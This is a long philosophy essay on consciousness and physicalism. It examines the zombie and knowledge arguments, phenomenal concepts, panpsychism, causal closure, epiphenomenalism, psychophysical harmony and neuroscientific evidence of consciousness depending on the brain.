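Chemists can explain a crystal by identifying its molecules and the bonds between them, because a crystal is a structure. A visual experience also has a structure, which is an arrangement of colours, and a function, which is to inform someone about their surroundings. But there seems to be more to the experience than its structure and function. If this argument works, better neuroscience won't close the explanatory gap, because it will only describe more structure and function.

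Functionalists reject step 3. Others question step 2, because facts about how parts are related can settle what the whole is like in itself, as the arrangement of bricks settles the shape of a wall. Defenders of the argument can answer that shape is still structure. The conclusion is also only about what people can deduce. A conclusion about what exists requires a further step, and the zombie argument is the most careful attempt to justify that step.

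### From conceivable to possible

Like other modern dualists, Chalmers counts something as conceivable only if perfect reasoning could not rule it out. Someone can doubt Pythagoras's theorem, but its being false is not conceivable in this sense, because perfect reasoning would rule that out. Kripke's example of water is more difficult. Nothing but H₂O could have been water, yet only experiments could reveal this, so "water is not H₂O" seems to describe something conceivable but impossible. If pain is a brain process in the same way that water is H₂O, zombies could also be conceivable but impossible.

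Chalmers answers that people who conceive that water is not H₂O might be picturing a planet whose oceans and rivers contain XYZ, philosophers' name for a clear, drinkable liquid with a different chemical make-up. Such a planet is possible, and the only mistake is to describe it as one where water is not H₂O.

Chalmers's version of the argument is called two-dimensional because we can consider the planet in two ways. First, we can suppose that it is our own. If chemists discovered that our oceans had always contained XYZ, we should conclude that water is XYZ, so "water is not H₂O" is true of the planet considered this way. Second, we can hold fixed that our water is H₂O and treat the planet as a way things might have been. The planet then has no water, and "water is not H₂O" is false of it.

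Kripke's other examples work similarly. Someone who conceives that heat is not the motion of molecules imagines a world where something else causes sensations of heat. Chalmers concludes that whatever is ideally conceivable is true of some possible world, if we consider that world as our own.

A physicalist might say that people misdescribe the zombie world too, and that it lacks only something that resembles experience. Kripke's answer was that anything that feels like pain is pain, whereas something can look like water without being water.

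There could still be a mistake on the physical side. Perhaps "mass" refers to whatever resists acceleration and attracts other masses in our world, and in the zombie world something different, which Chalmers calls "schmass", does the same job. The zombie world would then copy the structure of our physics but not the inner nature of our matter. If experience depends on that inner nature, Russellian monism is true. The full argument therefore runs roughly as follows:

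1. A world with all our physics and no experience is ideally conceivable.
2. If so, some possible world fits that description when we consider it as our own.
3. If there is such a world, then either an exact physical duplicate of our world could lack experience, or Russellian monism is true.
4. If an exact physical duplicate of our world could lack experience, physicalism is false.
5. So physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

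Chalmers words the conclusion this way because some people would call Russellian monism a radical kind of physicalism. It is not physicalism by the definition of "physical" used here, since it explains consciousness by something that physics leaves out. Physicalists therefore have to reject one of the steps in the argument.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Two-Dimensional Semantics* notes that critics disagree about where the argument goes wrong. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 37% of philosophers said zombies were conceivable but not possible, 24% said they were possible and 16% said they were inconceivable. Philosophers therefore reject the step from conceivable to possible more often than any other.

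### Does Mary gain only an ability?

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that when Mary sees the rose, she gains abilities, such as recognising red by sight, imagining it and remembering it, rather than learning a new fact. Similarly, someone who has read every book about cycling still has to learn to ride, but learning to ride doesn't teach them a fact that the books left out.

This may be part of what happens to Mary, but it is hard to believe it is all that happens. Someone looking at a specific shade of red knows what it is like to see it, yet a minute later they may be unable to imagine that exact shade or tell it from similar shades. Mary can also wonder whether roses look like *this* to other people, and her guess would be right or wrong in a way that an ability can't be.

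In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) compares Mary with her zombie duplicate. When Zombie Mary leaves her room, she too gains the ability to group red things by sight. If Mary gained only abilities, she would learn no more than the zombie does, but she seems to learn much more. Lewis's followers can object that this assumes zombies make sense, but then they need a separate argument against zombies, because what they say about Mary doesn't provide one.

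Jackson gave up his argument's conclusion in the late 1990s. In 1982 he had accepted that the non-physical qualities of experience have no effects on the brain, but he later decided that this undermined his argument. If those qualities have no effects, they don't cause Mary to gasp at the rose or to believe that she has learned something. Her brain would make her do both even without them, so her reaction is no evidence that they exist.

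Jackson concluded from this that the argument was wrong, but he still had to find the mistake. He explained it using the idea that experiences are representations. When Mary sees the rose, her brain starts to represent things in a new way, which gives her the impression of meeting a new property. But a brain can represent a property that nothing has, and Jackson thought her impression was an illusion. In his view, what she gains is the sort of ability Lewis described.

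So he changed sides mainly because of a problem about causation. According to Mørch, such worries are much of the reason physicalists in general hold their view, and some of them admit that they find the arguments against it fairly compelling. Many philosophers find it far more plausible that those arguments contain a mistake, even if they can't be sure where, than that consciousness relates to physical causes in any of the ways it would have to if it were non-physical.

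### Can anyone really conceive of a zombie?

If "conscious" simply meant having states that work in a certain way, a zombie would be as contradictory as a married bachelor, but few philosophers think the word means this. A more cautious physicalist may say that zombies seem conceivable only because we know so little about the brain. Chalmers replies that new discoveries will tell us more about structure and function. They could reveal a contradiction in the idea of a zombie only if our concept of experience were also about structure or function, and he thinks it isn't.

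Some critics say that nobody really imagines a zombie, because people only picture a body without picturing a mind, which is not the same as picturing the absence of a mind. Chalmers answers that we can conceive of a world without angels just by picturing a world and not picturing angels in it. He also points out that many of these objections don't apply to the duplicate who sees a slightly different shade.

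Richard Brown and others have turned the argument around. Brown's "shombies" are exact physical duplicates of people, with nothing non-physical added, who are conscious in just the way people are. The reversed argument goes like this:

1. Shombies are conceivable.
2. If shombies are conceivable, they are possible.
3. If shombies are possible, the physical facts are enough for consciousness.
4. If the physical facts are enough for consciousness, zombies are impossible.
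5. So zombies are impossible.

Zombies and shombies both seem conceivable at first. But if ideal conceivability guarantees possibility, one of them must contain a hidden contradiction, and it isn't obvious which. Brown concludes that nobody can settle the question by thought alone and that philosophers should give it less priority.

Cortesi (2026), in *The Conceivability Wars*, replies that physicalists who call zombies inconceivable must give up "phenomenal essentialism", the thesis that you can grasp what an experience essentially is by thinking of it in terms of how it feels. If zombies are inconceivable, a perfect reasoner could deduce your headache from the physical facts, and Cortesi argues that the headache would then be only an arrangement of physical things. If you could also grasp its essence just by having it, you would have discovered the essence of a brain state without any science,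 and as Lewis remarked, discoveries in neurophysiology are harder to make than that.

Baysan and Wildman, in *Physicalism or Anti-Physicalism*, try to answer both arguments. They think consciousness could have both physical and non-physical instances. A pain, for example, might be physical in a person and non-physical in a ghost. On their view, neither zombies nor their conscious counterparts settle whether physicalism is true.

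Shombies give us a reason to distrust first impressions of what is conceivable. But at best they leave physicalists and dualists even. To show that zombies are inconceivable, physicalists would need to find a contradiction in the idea, and nobody has found one.

### Two concepts of one property

Type-B materialists, physicalists who accept that there is a further question about experience, have a better reply. They agree that zombies are conceivable and that Mary learns something. But they think she learns an old fact in a new way, like someone who knows that the evening star is a planet and then learns that the morning star, which is also Venus, is one too. Mary already knew about the brain state people are in when they see red, and now she has a second concept of it.

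Ordinary examples of this kind face Max Black's objection to Smart. People pick out the morning star by a property it has, shining in the morning, and they seem to pick out pain by a further property, hurting. Type-B materialists therefore say that concepts of experience, called phenomenal concepts, are special because they refer to experiences directly.

Brian Loar compared phenomenal concepts, the concepts we use to think about our own experiences, to the concept of a kind of cactus that someone can recognise as "one of those" without knowing any botany. Others compare them to "now", since a person could know the whole history of the universe without knowing what time it is. David Papineau thinks they work like quotation marks. Someone thinks "that state: ___", and the experience itself fills the blank.

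Balog's *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (2012) develops the last idea. When you think about a pain you are having, she says, that pain is literally part of your thought. This would explain why Mary couldn't form the concept of experiencing red while in her room, since she had no experience of red to think with. It would also explain why zombies are conceivable. The concept contains no description of neurons or behaviour, so reasoning alone can't connect it to a physical description, even if it refers to a brain state. As Carruthers and Veillet (2007) argue in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, someone with all the physical information could still intelligibly think that *this* feeling might have been absent.

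If that is right, people would find a gap between brains and experience even in a purely physical world, so the gap would not be evidence against physicalism.

### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers argues that no theory of this kind can succeed. Let C be whatever special feature phenomenal concepts are supposed to have:

1. Either we can conceive of physical duplicates of ourselves who lack C, or we can't.
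2. If we can, there is a gap between the physical facts and C, so physics doesn't fully explain C.
3. If we can't, then the zombies we conceive of have C.
4. Those zombies don't have the knowledge of experience that we have.
5. So if they have C, C doesn't explain our knowledge.
6. So either physics doesn't explain C or C doesn't explain our knowledge.

Step 4 is the one that needs defending. Chalmers imagines two zombies arguing. One says that nobody is phenomenally conscious, and the other disagrees. In our world the second would be right, but in a zombie world the first seems to be right. Similarly, Zombie Mary could learn to think "I am in this state now" when she sees the rose, but she couldn't learn what seeing red is like, because there is nothing it is like for her to see red.

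Someone who compares phenomenal concepts to "now" might say that the real Mary learns no more than a person who finds out what time it is. Chalmers disagrees, because only someone located in time can be unsure whether it is now noon. Someone who knew all the physical facts could still wonder what seeing red is like for Mary, whatever their own place or time.

Philosophers are still proposing ways to avoid this dilemma. In 2023 Murillo-Lara objected that zombies are a poor test because they lack a kind of mental state that we have. If sharing our knowledge requires having all our psychological attributes, zombies could never share it, whatever C is. Sasaki (2025), in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy and the Master Argument*, recommends combining the strategy with illusionism. An illusionist can say that C only has to explain why we *believe* we have this special knowledge. That would avoid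 the dilemma, but type-B materialists could no longer take experience at face value, which is what attracted them to the strategy.

Balog probably has the best answer. She says the dilemma depends on how we describe C. If we describe it in physical terms, as a brain state that forms part of a thought about itself, physics can explain it, but the description doesn't show why the thinker knows what pain is like. If we describe C as a thought with a felt pain in it, it's clear why the thinker knows this, but physics can't explain C under that description. Physicalists say these are two descriptions of the same fact.

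If so, Chalmers has found a second gap of the same kind. But he can conclude from it that C is not physical only if he assumes that such gaps reflect gaps in reality, which type-B materialists deny. Balog calls the result a stalemate. Each side can defeat the other from its own starting assumptions, so the choice between them has to depend on which overall theory is simpler and explains more.

This works as a defence of physicalism, because it shows that the dilemma doesn't refute the view. But the strategy now achieves less than its supporters hoped. Balog still says it gives a physical explanation of why the gap exists, which is hard to reconcile with her admission that no physical description of C explains our knowledge of experience. Chalmers thinks accepting the new gap is the most reasonable option for type-B materialists, but he adds that they then need some other reason to believe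 gaps like this are harmless.

In *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, the cognitive scientist Bradley Love (2026) argues that scientific findings must be available to any observer, while experience is defined by how things appear from one point of view. No scientific theory could therefore capture what an experience is like, even if every mental event is a physical event. If Love is right, we should expect a permanent gap in explanation whether or not physicalism is true. But Balog and Papineau were trying to explain how a single event could have two descriptions that no reasoning can connect, and Love's argument doesn't explain this.

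### Do the same arguments defeat panpsychism?

Panpsychists often use zombies against physicalists, but a similar argument threatens their own view. Philip Goff, now one of panpsychism's best-known defenders, was once a critic. In 2009 Goff argued in *Why Panpsychism doesn’t Help Us Explain Consciousness* along these lines:

1. We can conceive of a physical duplicate of a person whose particles have all the experiences that panpsychists attribute to them, but who has no experience as a whole.
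2. If such a panpsychist zombie is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, the experiences of particles do not constitute human experiences.
4. So the experiences of particles do not constitute human experiences.

Panpsychists reply that their explanatory gap is smaller, because they only have to explain how one kind of experience arises from another. *Combination for Panpsychists* accepts that this reply is available to them but concludes that panpsychism is still weakened, since its main attraction was its promise to fill the gap.

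Panpsychists also find it harder than physicalists to reject step 2, because most panpsychists rely on the claim that people know the inner nature of their experiences by having them. They can still appeal to an unknown relation that joins small minds, such as Goff's phenomenal bonding.

Panprotopsychists are better placed, because they say nobody knows the inner nature of matter. When people imagine a zombie, they keep the structure of the brain but leave out its inner nature. If they understood that nature, they might see that a duplicate that shared it would have to be conscious. But panprotopsychists are then explaining experience by something they can't describe.

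In *Against the Middle Ground*, Cutter argues that no form of Russellian monism is a stable compromise. He thinks people who reject physicalism because of arguments like the zombie argument should reject Russellian monism on similar grounds and become dualists.

These arguments don't apply to dualists, because dualists don't claim that anyone could deduce experience from something more basic. They say that a law of nature connects brains to experiences, and they expect zombies to be possible in a world without that law. Emergent panpsychists can say the same about the laws that produce larger minds. If the arguments from gaps succeed, they therefore favour views that add basic laws over views on which human experience can be explained without them.

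### Can panpsychists explain space and time?

Aleksiev (2021), in *Explanatory Gaps against Physicalism and Panpsychism*, argues that panpsychists also face a gap in the other direction. He agrees with them that physicalists can't explain experience, but he thinks panpsychists can't explain the structure of the physical world. His target is the view that everything basic consists only of experience. The argument goes roughly as follows:

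1. If everything basic consists only of experience, then experience must account for spacetime.
2. Spacetime has a metric, which fixes how far apart events are.
3. Human experience has no such metric, and more basic experiences are presumably like ours in this respect.
4. So there is an explanatory gap between experience and spacetime.
5. This kind of panpsychism is incompatible with such a gap.
6. So this kind of panpsychism is false.

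A visual field does have a spatial layout, in which one star can look higher than another or farther to the left. But a coin held at arm's length can cover the moon, and neither one's appearance shows how many metres away it is. The metric of spacetime is also stranger than anything in a visual field. In relativity theory, the interval between two events is zero if light could travel directly from one to the other through empty space, even if they are in different galaxies. In *Missing Entities*, Aleksiev extends the worry to other parts of physics, including quantum states.

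A panpsychist could reject step 3 and say that the most basic experiences are very different from ours. But if they have a structure that no human experience has, it becomes less clear why we should call them experiences, and the view moves toward panprotopsychism.

Another reply is spacetime functionalism, the view that spacetime is whatever plays a certain role in physics. If this is right, experiences don't have to resemble spacetime, as long as the relations between them play that role. This suits Russellian panpsychists, who already think that physics describes only what things do. Aleksiev rejects the reply. Even if it works in principle, panpsychists still have to say which relation between experiences plays the role, and nobody has found one. Chalmers and Albahari noticed the same problem with distance.

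Panpsychists could instead accept that some physical structure is basic and does not consist of experience. They would keep the view that experience exists throughout nature but lose the simplicity of a single basic ingredient. Aleksiev suggests keeping Russell's account of physics and looking for an inner nature of matter that isn't experience. Physicalists and dualists don't have this problem, because they can treat spacetime as part of the basic physical world.

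### What a pain reveals about itself

Kripke claims that anything that feels like pain is pain. This is hard to deny, and most physicalists don't need to deny it. The claim implies that feeling a certain way is enough to make something a pain, but not that there is nothing more to a pain than how it feels.

Cortesi first says only that how a pain feels is at least part of its essence, but later he treats experiences as "essentially and entirely phenomenal", a much stronger claim. He defends phenomenal essentialism by pointing out that it would be absurd to say an excruciating feeling might not really be pain. But this supports only the weaker claim, which a physicalist can accept.

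He also argues that if a pain had a nature hidden behind its appearance, we could ask whether the appearance had a hidden nature too, and so on without end, unless some appearance is nothing more than how it appears. A physicalist can answer that the appearance is itself a brain event, with many features that don't appear to the person having it. Balog takes this kind of position, arguing that feeling a pain reveals something essential about it, but not everything that the same state is under other descriptions.

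Introspection can't settle whether pain is physical, because a pain could involve neurons that we don't notice. But physicalists have not shown how the hurting could be a feature of a brain process. Their view implies that pain has physical features that introspection doesn't reveal, and the main reason to believe this is the general case for physicalism rather than anything about pain.

Russellian monists agree with physicalists that our concepts leave something out, but they think our concepts of matter do this, whereas physicalists think our concepts of experience do. Physicalists therefore reject their opponents' premise that someone who attends to a pain, and thinks of it only as feeling like *this*, grasps the whole of what that pain is.

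## Can non-physical consciousness affect the body?

Frank Jackson stopped believing in non-physical experiences because he could not accept that they had no effects. Probably the most influential argument for physicalism is based on the same worry. Suppose a woman wakes up with her arm bent awkwardly beneath her. It hurts, so she moves it. A physiologist could explain the movement without mentioning pain. The arm's position stimulates nerves, which send electrical signals to the brain. Neurons there release chemicals that set off other neurons, until a signal travels back down the arm and the muscles contract. If this account is complete, a pain separate from these physical events seems to have no effect on the movement.

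The principle that such accounts are always complete is causal closure. It says that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, meaning one that is enough to bring the event about by itself. It allows that some events, perhaps including some quantum events, have no cause. The argument then goes like this:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
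2. The woman's pain causes her arm to move.
3. Her pain is not an extra cause, on top of a sufficient physical one.
4. So her pain is physical.

Dualists have to deny one of the premises. Interactionists deny step 1. They think some events in the brain happen only because of an experience, so the physiologist's account must have a gap. Epiphenomenalists deny step 2 and say that the brain both produces the pain and moves the arm, while the pain itself does nothing. Those who deny step 3 say the movement is overdetermined, like the death of someone hit at once by two bullets, either of which would have been fatal.

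Few philosophers accept overdetermination. Two fatal bullets rarely arrive together, but an experience and a brain state would each have to be enough to cause the same action every time anyone acted on a feeling. The psychophysical laws connecting pains to movements would have to produce exactly the same effects as the physical laws, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

The closure argument differs from an older objection that Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia put to Descartes in the 1640s. She could not understand how an immaterial soul could move a body at all. Dualists usually reply, following Hume, that nobody really understands how physical causes produce their effects either, since people only observe that one thing regularly follows another. That is a reasonable answer to Elisabeth, but it doesn't answer the closure argument, because the evidence might show that souls don't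 move bodies even if they could.

### Is the physical world closed?

David Papineau argues that biologists have found no sign of emergent minds influencing cells and brains, and he uses this both to object to such minds and to defend closure. Mørch considers this stronger evidence than any general principle of physics. She also points out that nobody has mapped every physical detail of the brain, so signs of non-physical influence could still turn up. An interactionist might add that much of the detailed work is on isolated cells, where one wouldn't expect a mind to intervene. But this reply becomes less convincing the longer researchers study living brains without finding an anomaly.

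The physicist Sean Carroll argues from particle physics instead. In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (2021), he explains that a single theory, the "Core Theory", covers all the particles and forces that matter in everyday life, though not dark matter or the Big Bang. Experiments have confirmed it for interactions that transfer up to about 100 billion electron volts of energy, and the chemical reactions in living things involve less than 100. For the theory to fail in brains, physicists would have to be wrong about its range by a factor of more than a billion. Carroll argues that if undiscovered fields were strong enough to affect neurons, experiments would have detected them long ago.

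Carroll argues that the Core Theory applies even to something as complicated as a brain, although physicists test it by colliding a few particles at a time. In the theory, a field at any point responds only to what is happening at that point, so an electron obeys the same equations in a brain as in a rock. A brain is also a mild environment by the standards of particle physics, since its roughly 10²⁷ particles are so spread out that it is "practically empty space".

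Interactionists' best option is strong emergence, the idea that complex systems obey basic laws of their own, which don't follow from the laws governing their parts. Some philosophers of science take this seriously for chemistry and biology. Carroll concedes that existing data don't strictly rule out laws that take effect only in very complex arrangements of particles, but such laws would violate the principle that a field at any point responds only to what is at that point. Mørch points out that most believers in strong emergence also expect to find it in molecules and in the cells of plants and bacteria. Dualists would then have to say that all these things are conscious, or explain why the new behaviour has a mental cause in brains and a physical cause everywhere else.

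Carroll has not proved that closure is true. The experiments he relies on did not involve conscious brains, and his arguments against new fields don't apply directly to a soul that isn't a field. But he is right that interactionists need to make a definite proposal. They might propose that mental states slightly change the charges of particles in the brain, or the probabilities of quantum events. They would then have to say which states do this and by how much. Nobody has evidence that anything like this happens.

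### Does energy conservation settle the matter?

Many people think that the conservation of energy rules out interactionism. If a non-physical mind made a neuron fire, it would apparently add energy to the brain, and energy is never created or destroyed. One reply is that the mind might only give back energy it had received from the brain, so the total would stay the same. In 2007 the philosopher Ole Koksvik objected that the evidence may support a stricter law, under which *physical* energy alone is conserved, though Mørch thinks this is debatable.

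Alin Cucu and the philosopher of physics J. Brian Pitts have raised a more basic problem. Energy conservation depends on a symmetry in time, as the mathematician Emmy Noether showed in 1918. Roughly, this symmetry means that the laws governing a system are the same at every moment. If gravity became stronger every afternoon, someone could lift a weight in the morning, drop it after lunch, and get out more energy than they put in. Energy would not be conserved because the symmetry would be broken.

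A mind that acted on a brain at seven o'clock but not at eight would also break the symmetry at that place and time, so physicists would have no reason to expect energy to be conserved there. Anyone who insists that energy must be conserved in the brain is assuming that no mind is acting on it, which is the conclusion the argument was meant to support.

Physicalists can answer that the symmetry has held everywhere physicists have looked, and that it would be strange if human brains were the exception. This is a sensible reason to doubt interactionism, but like Papineau's, it depends on how thoroughly people have looked for anomalies in brains. The conservation argument therefore adds less to the case for closure than its popularity suggests.

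### How could people report experiences that do nothing?

Epiphenomenalists accept closure, so they don't have to predict any anomalies. They generally admit that their view is unattractive, since it implies that nobody has ever eaten because of how food tastes or hugged a child because of a feeling of love. The philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote that if wanting something never causes anyone to reach for it, "it's the end of the world." Epiphenomenalists reply that an unwelcome conclusion can still be true, and that people can't learn what their feelings cause by introspecting on them.

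Reports of pain are a harder problem. On this view, the woman's pain plays no part in making her say "my arm hurts". Chalmers answers the debunking argument by saying that direct awareness of a pain justifies the belief in it, whatever caused the belief. This may explain how she knows she is in pain now, but it doesn't apply to her words, which would have been the same without any pain. It also doesn't obviously apply to her memory of the pain the next day, which depends on brain traces that the pain did not cause.

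Epiphenomenalists can say that the same brain state causes both a person's pain and her words about it. Her words could then be good evidence of pain, just as a falling barometer is good evidence of a storm because low air pressure causes both. But people learned to trust barometers by checking them against the weather. A doctor can't check a patient's pain separately from what the patient says and does, and the patient's own memories of past pains are stored in a brain that, on this view, no pain has ever affected. Epiphenomenalism is consistent, but it requires a great deal of trust in the laws by which brain states produce experiences.

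### Why does fire hurt?

William James thought that evolution gave a reason to reject epiphenomenalism. Burning and suffocation usually feel bad, while eating and breathing usually feel good. This makes sense if bad feelings make animals avoid things and good feelings attract them, since animals that enjoyed being burned would soon die out. But if feelings have no effects, natural selection can't favour one feeling over another, and it would be a coincidence that they suit our needs.

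Some epiphenomenalists answer that evolution produces useless by-products. The weight of a polar bear's coat doesn't help the bear, but warm coats tend to be heavy. Experience might likewise be a by-product of useful brain states. This could explain why animals have experiences, but not why the brain state that makes them flee from fire comes with pain instead of pleasure.

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent still finds James's argument convincing. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), he writes that a consciousness with no effects would be "implausibly fine-tuned", because it looks like a well-developed system for reinforcing useful behaviour but would be only a narrative. He thinks there is a 20% chance that new laws of physics connected with consciousness exist. But he says he is still struggling even to sketch a theory in which consciousness has effects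 and which explains why it seems so well adapted.

Even if experiences affect the body, natural selection alone does not explain why burned animals feel pain rather than pleasure. Selection can explain why they pull away, but what they feel while doing so depends on which feelings cause which movements. If pain made animals approach things and pleasure made them withdraw, selection would favour animals that felt pleasure when burned, because the pleasure would make them escape. These animals would survive as well as real ones do. The philosophers William Robinson and Joseph Corabi have argued along these lines that interactionists and physicalists have as much left to explain as epiphenomenalists.

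James's argument therefore works only if something about pain itself makes us avoid it. Mørch has defended this idea, which she calls the phenomenal powers view. On her view, the way pain feels makes its subject try to avoid it, so the link between pain and avoidance is no accident. Many people will find this natural, though Hume would say they are merely used to seeing the two together.

### Psychophysical harmony

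The fit between pain and avoidance is part of a broader pattern that Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett call psychophysical harmony. In *Psychophysical Harmony*, they argue that experiences match behaviour and speech in ways that look extremely lucky. They first assume dualism and causal closure, but later argue that the puzzle doesn't depend on either.

In our world, the brain state that makes the woman move her bent arm (X) comes with pain, and the one that makes her reach for more toast at breakfast (Y) comes with pleasure. We can imagine a world with the same physical laws and the same particles in the same places, but with psychophysical laws that pair X with pleasure and Y with pain. There, the woman wakes up feeling intense pleasure, pulls her arm free and complains that it hurt. At breakfast she feels pain with every bite of toast, but she calls it delicious and takes another slice.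 She is as healthy as her counterpart in our world, and her species evolved in the same way, because every physical event is the same.

Nothing in biology explains why we don't live in that world. Biologists can explain why humans have a brain state that makes them avoid injury, but natural selection has no influence over which experience the psychophysical laws attach to that state. The swap is only one of countless possible mismatches. Cutter and Crummett suggest that the simplest psychophysical law might give every brain state the same experience of a buzzing noise.

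In our world, people's experiences fit what they have reason to do. For example, pain is bad, and people avoid it. Experiences also fit what people say about them. The brain causing both the experience and the report doesn't fully explain this fit. Cutter and Crummett compare two machines that print words and make sounds. One always crunches before printing "HIGH" and buzzes softly before printing "LOUD". The other makes a high sound before "HIGH" and a loud one before "LOUD". A shared mechanism would explain why each word regularly goes with a certain sound in either machine, but not why the second machine's words accurately describe its sounds.

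Some of the match between experiences and reports is less surprising than it looks. If people had always felt bliss when injured, their word "pain" might mean bliss, and the woman's complaint would be true. Cutter and Crummett accept a version of this for colour words but think it explains only part of the match. People also say that their experience of red is more like orange than like green, and that agony is a bad thing to feel. These statements would be false under many other possible laws, whatever people called their experiences.

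### Who has to explain the harmony?

Cutter and Crummett conclude that harmony is strong evidence for God, or at least for a universe that tends toward what is valuable. They illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers. If someone starts out thinking atheism ten times as probable as theism, and harmony is 50 times as likely if God exists as if God does not, they should end up thinking theism five times as probable as atheism. The arithmetic is correct, but there is no agreed way to measure how likely harmony would be without God, and people disagree about how probable God's existence is before harmony is considered. Montesinos, Lawal and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Critique of the Argument from Psychophysical Harmony*, add that the world contains a good deal of disharmony, which they think fits a general tendency toward value better than it fits a perfect creator.

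Physicalists like Dennett have the simplest answer to the puzzle. If being in pain is simply having a state that does what pain does, the swapped world is contradictory and there is no luck to explain. Anyone who already finds this account of pain convincing can ignore the puzzle.

Type-B materialists, who accept that zombies are conceivable, have more difficulty explaining why experiences fit the behaviour they accompany. They can say that pain is identical to state X, so X could not have been pleasure, and that an identity needs no further explanation. But they usually admit that no one could work out which experience X is by reasoning alone. Someone who knew only the physical facts would have no reason to expect the experience that fits, so it still seems lucky that the identities turned out this way. The case of the animals on fire shows that interactionists have to explain why their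 laws make pain repel.

Others deny that there is any harmony between pain and behaviour. If nothing is really good or bad, pain gives nobody a reason to avoid it, so there is no match to explain. A more moderate version holds that pain is bad only because people dislike or avoid it, so any experience that came with state X would have been bad. Cutter and Crummett reply that a disembodied mind with all the experiences of a torture victim would be in a terrible state, even though it had no body with which to avoid anything. This example is persuasive, though it assumes that such a mind could have the same experiences. Neither version explains why people's reports about their experiences are true.

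Panpsychists can argue that harmony between experience and behaviour is less surprising if experience is present throughout nature. Most experience would then probably belong to things like electrons, which have no behaviour for it to suit. Harmony would be a rare exception among a vast number of mismatches, and a lottery win is less surprising when many people have bought tickets. Critics of this kind of reasoning answer that other people's tickets don't improve anyone's own chances, so the existence of many mismatched particles doesn't make it any likelier that *human* experiences would match.

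### Do Russellian monists avoid the choice?

Russellian monists say they can accept everything physicists have discovered about causes and still hold that non-physical experience affects the body. In their view, physics describes the structure of what happens in the brain, and experience, or something that gives rise to it, has that structure. They reject a narrow version of causal closure, which says that every physical effect has a cause with only physical properties, because they think a structure can't exist unless something has it. They accept a broad version, which says only that physical laws cover all the causal relations needed to explain physical events, and they argue that the scientific evidence supports nothing stronger.

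Carroll is not persuaded, because he thinks mental states would play no useful role. If a physical state always leads to a certain mental state, which always leads to a certain behaviour, one could predict the behaviour just as well from the physical state alone. In *A Surprise Point of Agreement With Sean Carroll* (2021), Goff replies that a programmer can explain what Microsoft Word does without mentioning the laptop's hardware, but that doesn't mean the hardware does nothing. If consciousness underlies behaviour as hardware underlies software, Goff thinks it has as much of a causal role as anyone could reasonably want.

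The comparison is a reply to Carroll's objection that experience does nothing, provided that structures need something to underlie them. If they don't, as some philosophers hold, experience is again unnecessary. But the comparison also shows a weakness in the view. Word runs equally well on many kinds of hardware, and likewise, if pleasure had the structure that pain actually has, the woman's arm would move in exactly the same way. On this view pain underlies the movement, but the fact that it *hurts* doesn't explain why the arm moves away. Most people who say that pain makes them pull back probably mean that they do so because it hurts.

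Russellian monists can claim more if they adopt Mørch's phenomenal powers view, on which pleasure could not have played pain's role. But they then need the woman's own pain to have the power, which brings back the combination problem. If the experiences of particles constitute her pain, it can share in their effects, but nobody has shown how they could constitute it. If her pain is instead something new that they produce, it has nothing left to underlie, because the particles' experiences already underlie everything physical in her brain. Her pain would be idle or redundant, as it is for dualists. Mørch's preferred solution is that the particles' experiences fuse into one, which takes over their role, but the particles in a brain show no clear sign of merging.

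### Do idealists?

Berkeley's followers can dismiss the closure argument quickly. They think that nerves and muscles are collections of perceptions, and that scientists have discovered which perceptions regularly follow others. Pain could then have effects, because everything involved is mental. But this doesn't show that pain has the effects people think it has. If God gives us our perceptions of the physical world, as Berkeley believed, then God seems to cause the perception of a moving arm, and the pain only precedes it.

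Phenomenalists are worse off, even though their view sounds similar. For them, a physical object is a potential for experiences, and these potentials are not mental. The evidence for closure then suggests that changes in these potentials come entirely from other potentials. Mørch points out that this leaves phenomenalists with the same three choices as dualists: experiences have no physical effects, they are redundant causes, or the evidence for closure is misleading.

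Kastrup's kind of idealism does better. He holds that brain activity is what a person's inner life looks like from outside, so a pain and the matching brain activity aren't competing causes of an arm's movement. This keeps both closure and mental causation, as long as the experiences behind the brain's appearance follow the regularities that physicists have found. But Cutter and Crummett think idealists have to explain harmony too. A defender of Kastrup's view has to say why the experience that looks from outside like someone pulling away from a flame feels painful rather than pleasant.

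## Does dependence on the brain show that the brain produces consciousness?

Nobody in this debate denies that experience depends on the brain in some way. Mørch gives the example of Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker who survived an accident that shot a metal rod through his brain. People had liked him and thought him balanced, but afterwards they found him coarse and said he was "no longer Gage".

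Physicalists, dualists and idealists can all accept that brain damage changes people. The details of those changes may be more useful for deciding between their views, because all the views are compatible with the details but only some lead us to expect them.

### Damage, currents and drugs

In 1983 Josef Zihl and colleagues described a woman who had lost tissue on both sides of the back of her brain. She could still see colours and shapes, but she could hardly see movement. Tea pouring from a pot looked frozen to her, and people seemed to jump from place to place. Researchers had already found neurons that respond to movement in a similar part of monkeys' brains, so they should have expected roughly this loss.

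Electrical stimulation is better evidence of cause and effect. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients to find where their seizures start, and researchers can pass small currents through them while the patient is awake. *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization* (Lyu, Allen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 660 sites near the midline of the brain in 63 patients. At about 16% of the sites, the current caused a simple sensation or movement in part of the body. At about 13%, it caused something more complex, such as a feeling of floating in space. At nearly two-thirds, it caused nothing the patients could report, even though some of these sites were only millimetres from ones where it had an effect.

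Patients reported an effect in only 3 of 1,837 sham trials, when no current flowed. The researchers discarded effects that did not recur or did not grow with the current, which makes the results look tidier than the raw data. But this filtering can't explain why a current in one place makes someone feel that they are floating while a current a few millimetres away does nothing.

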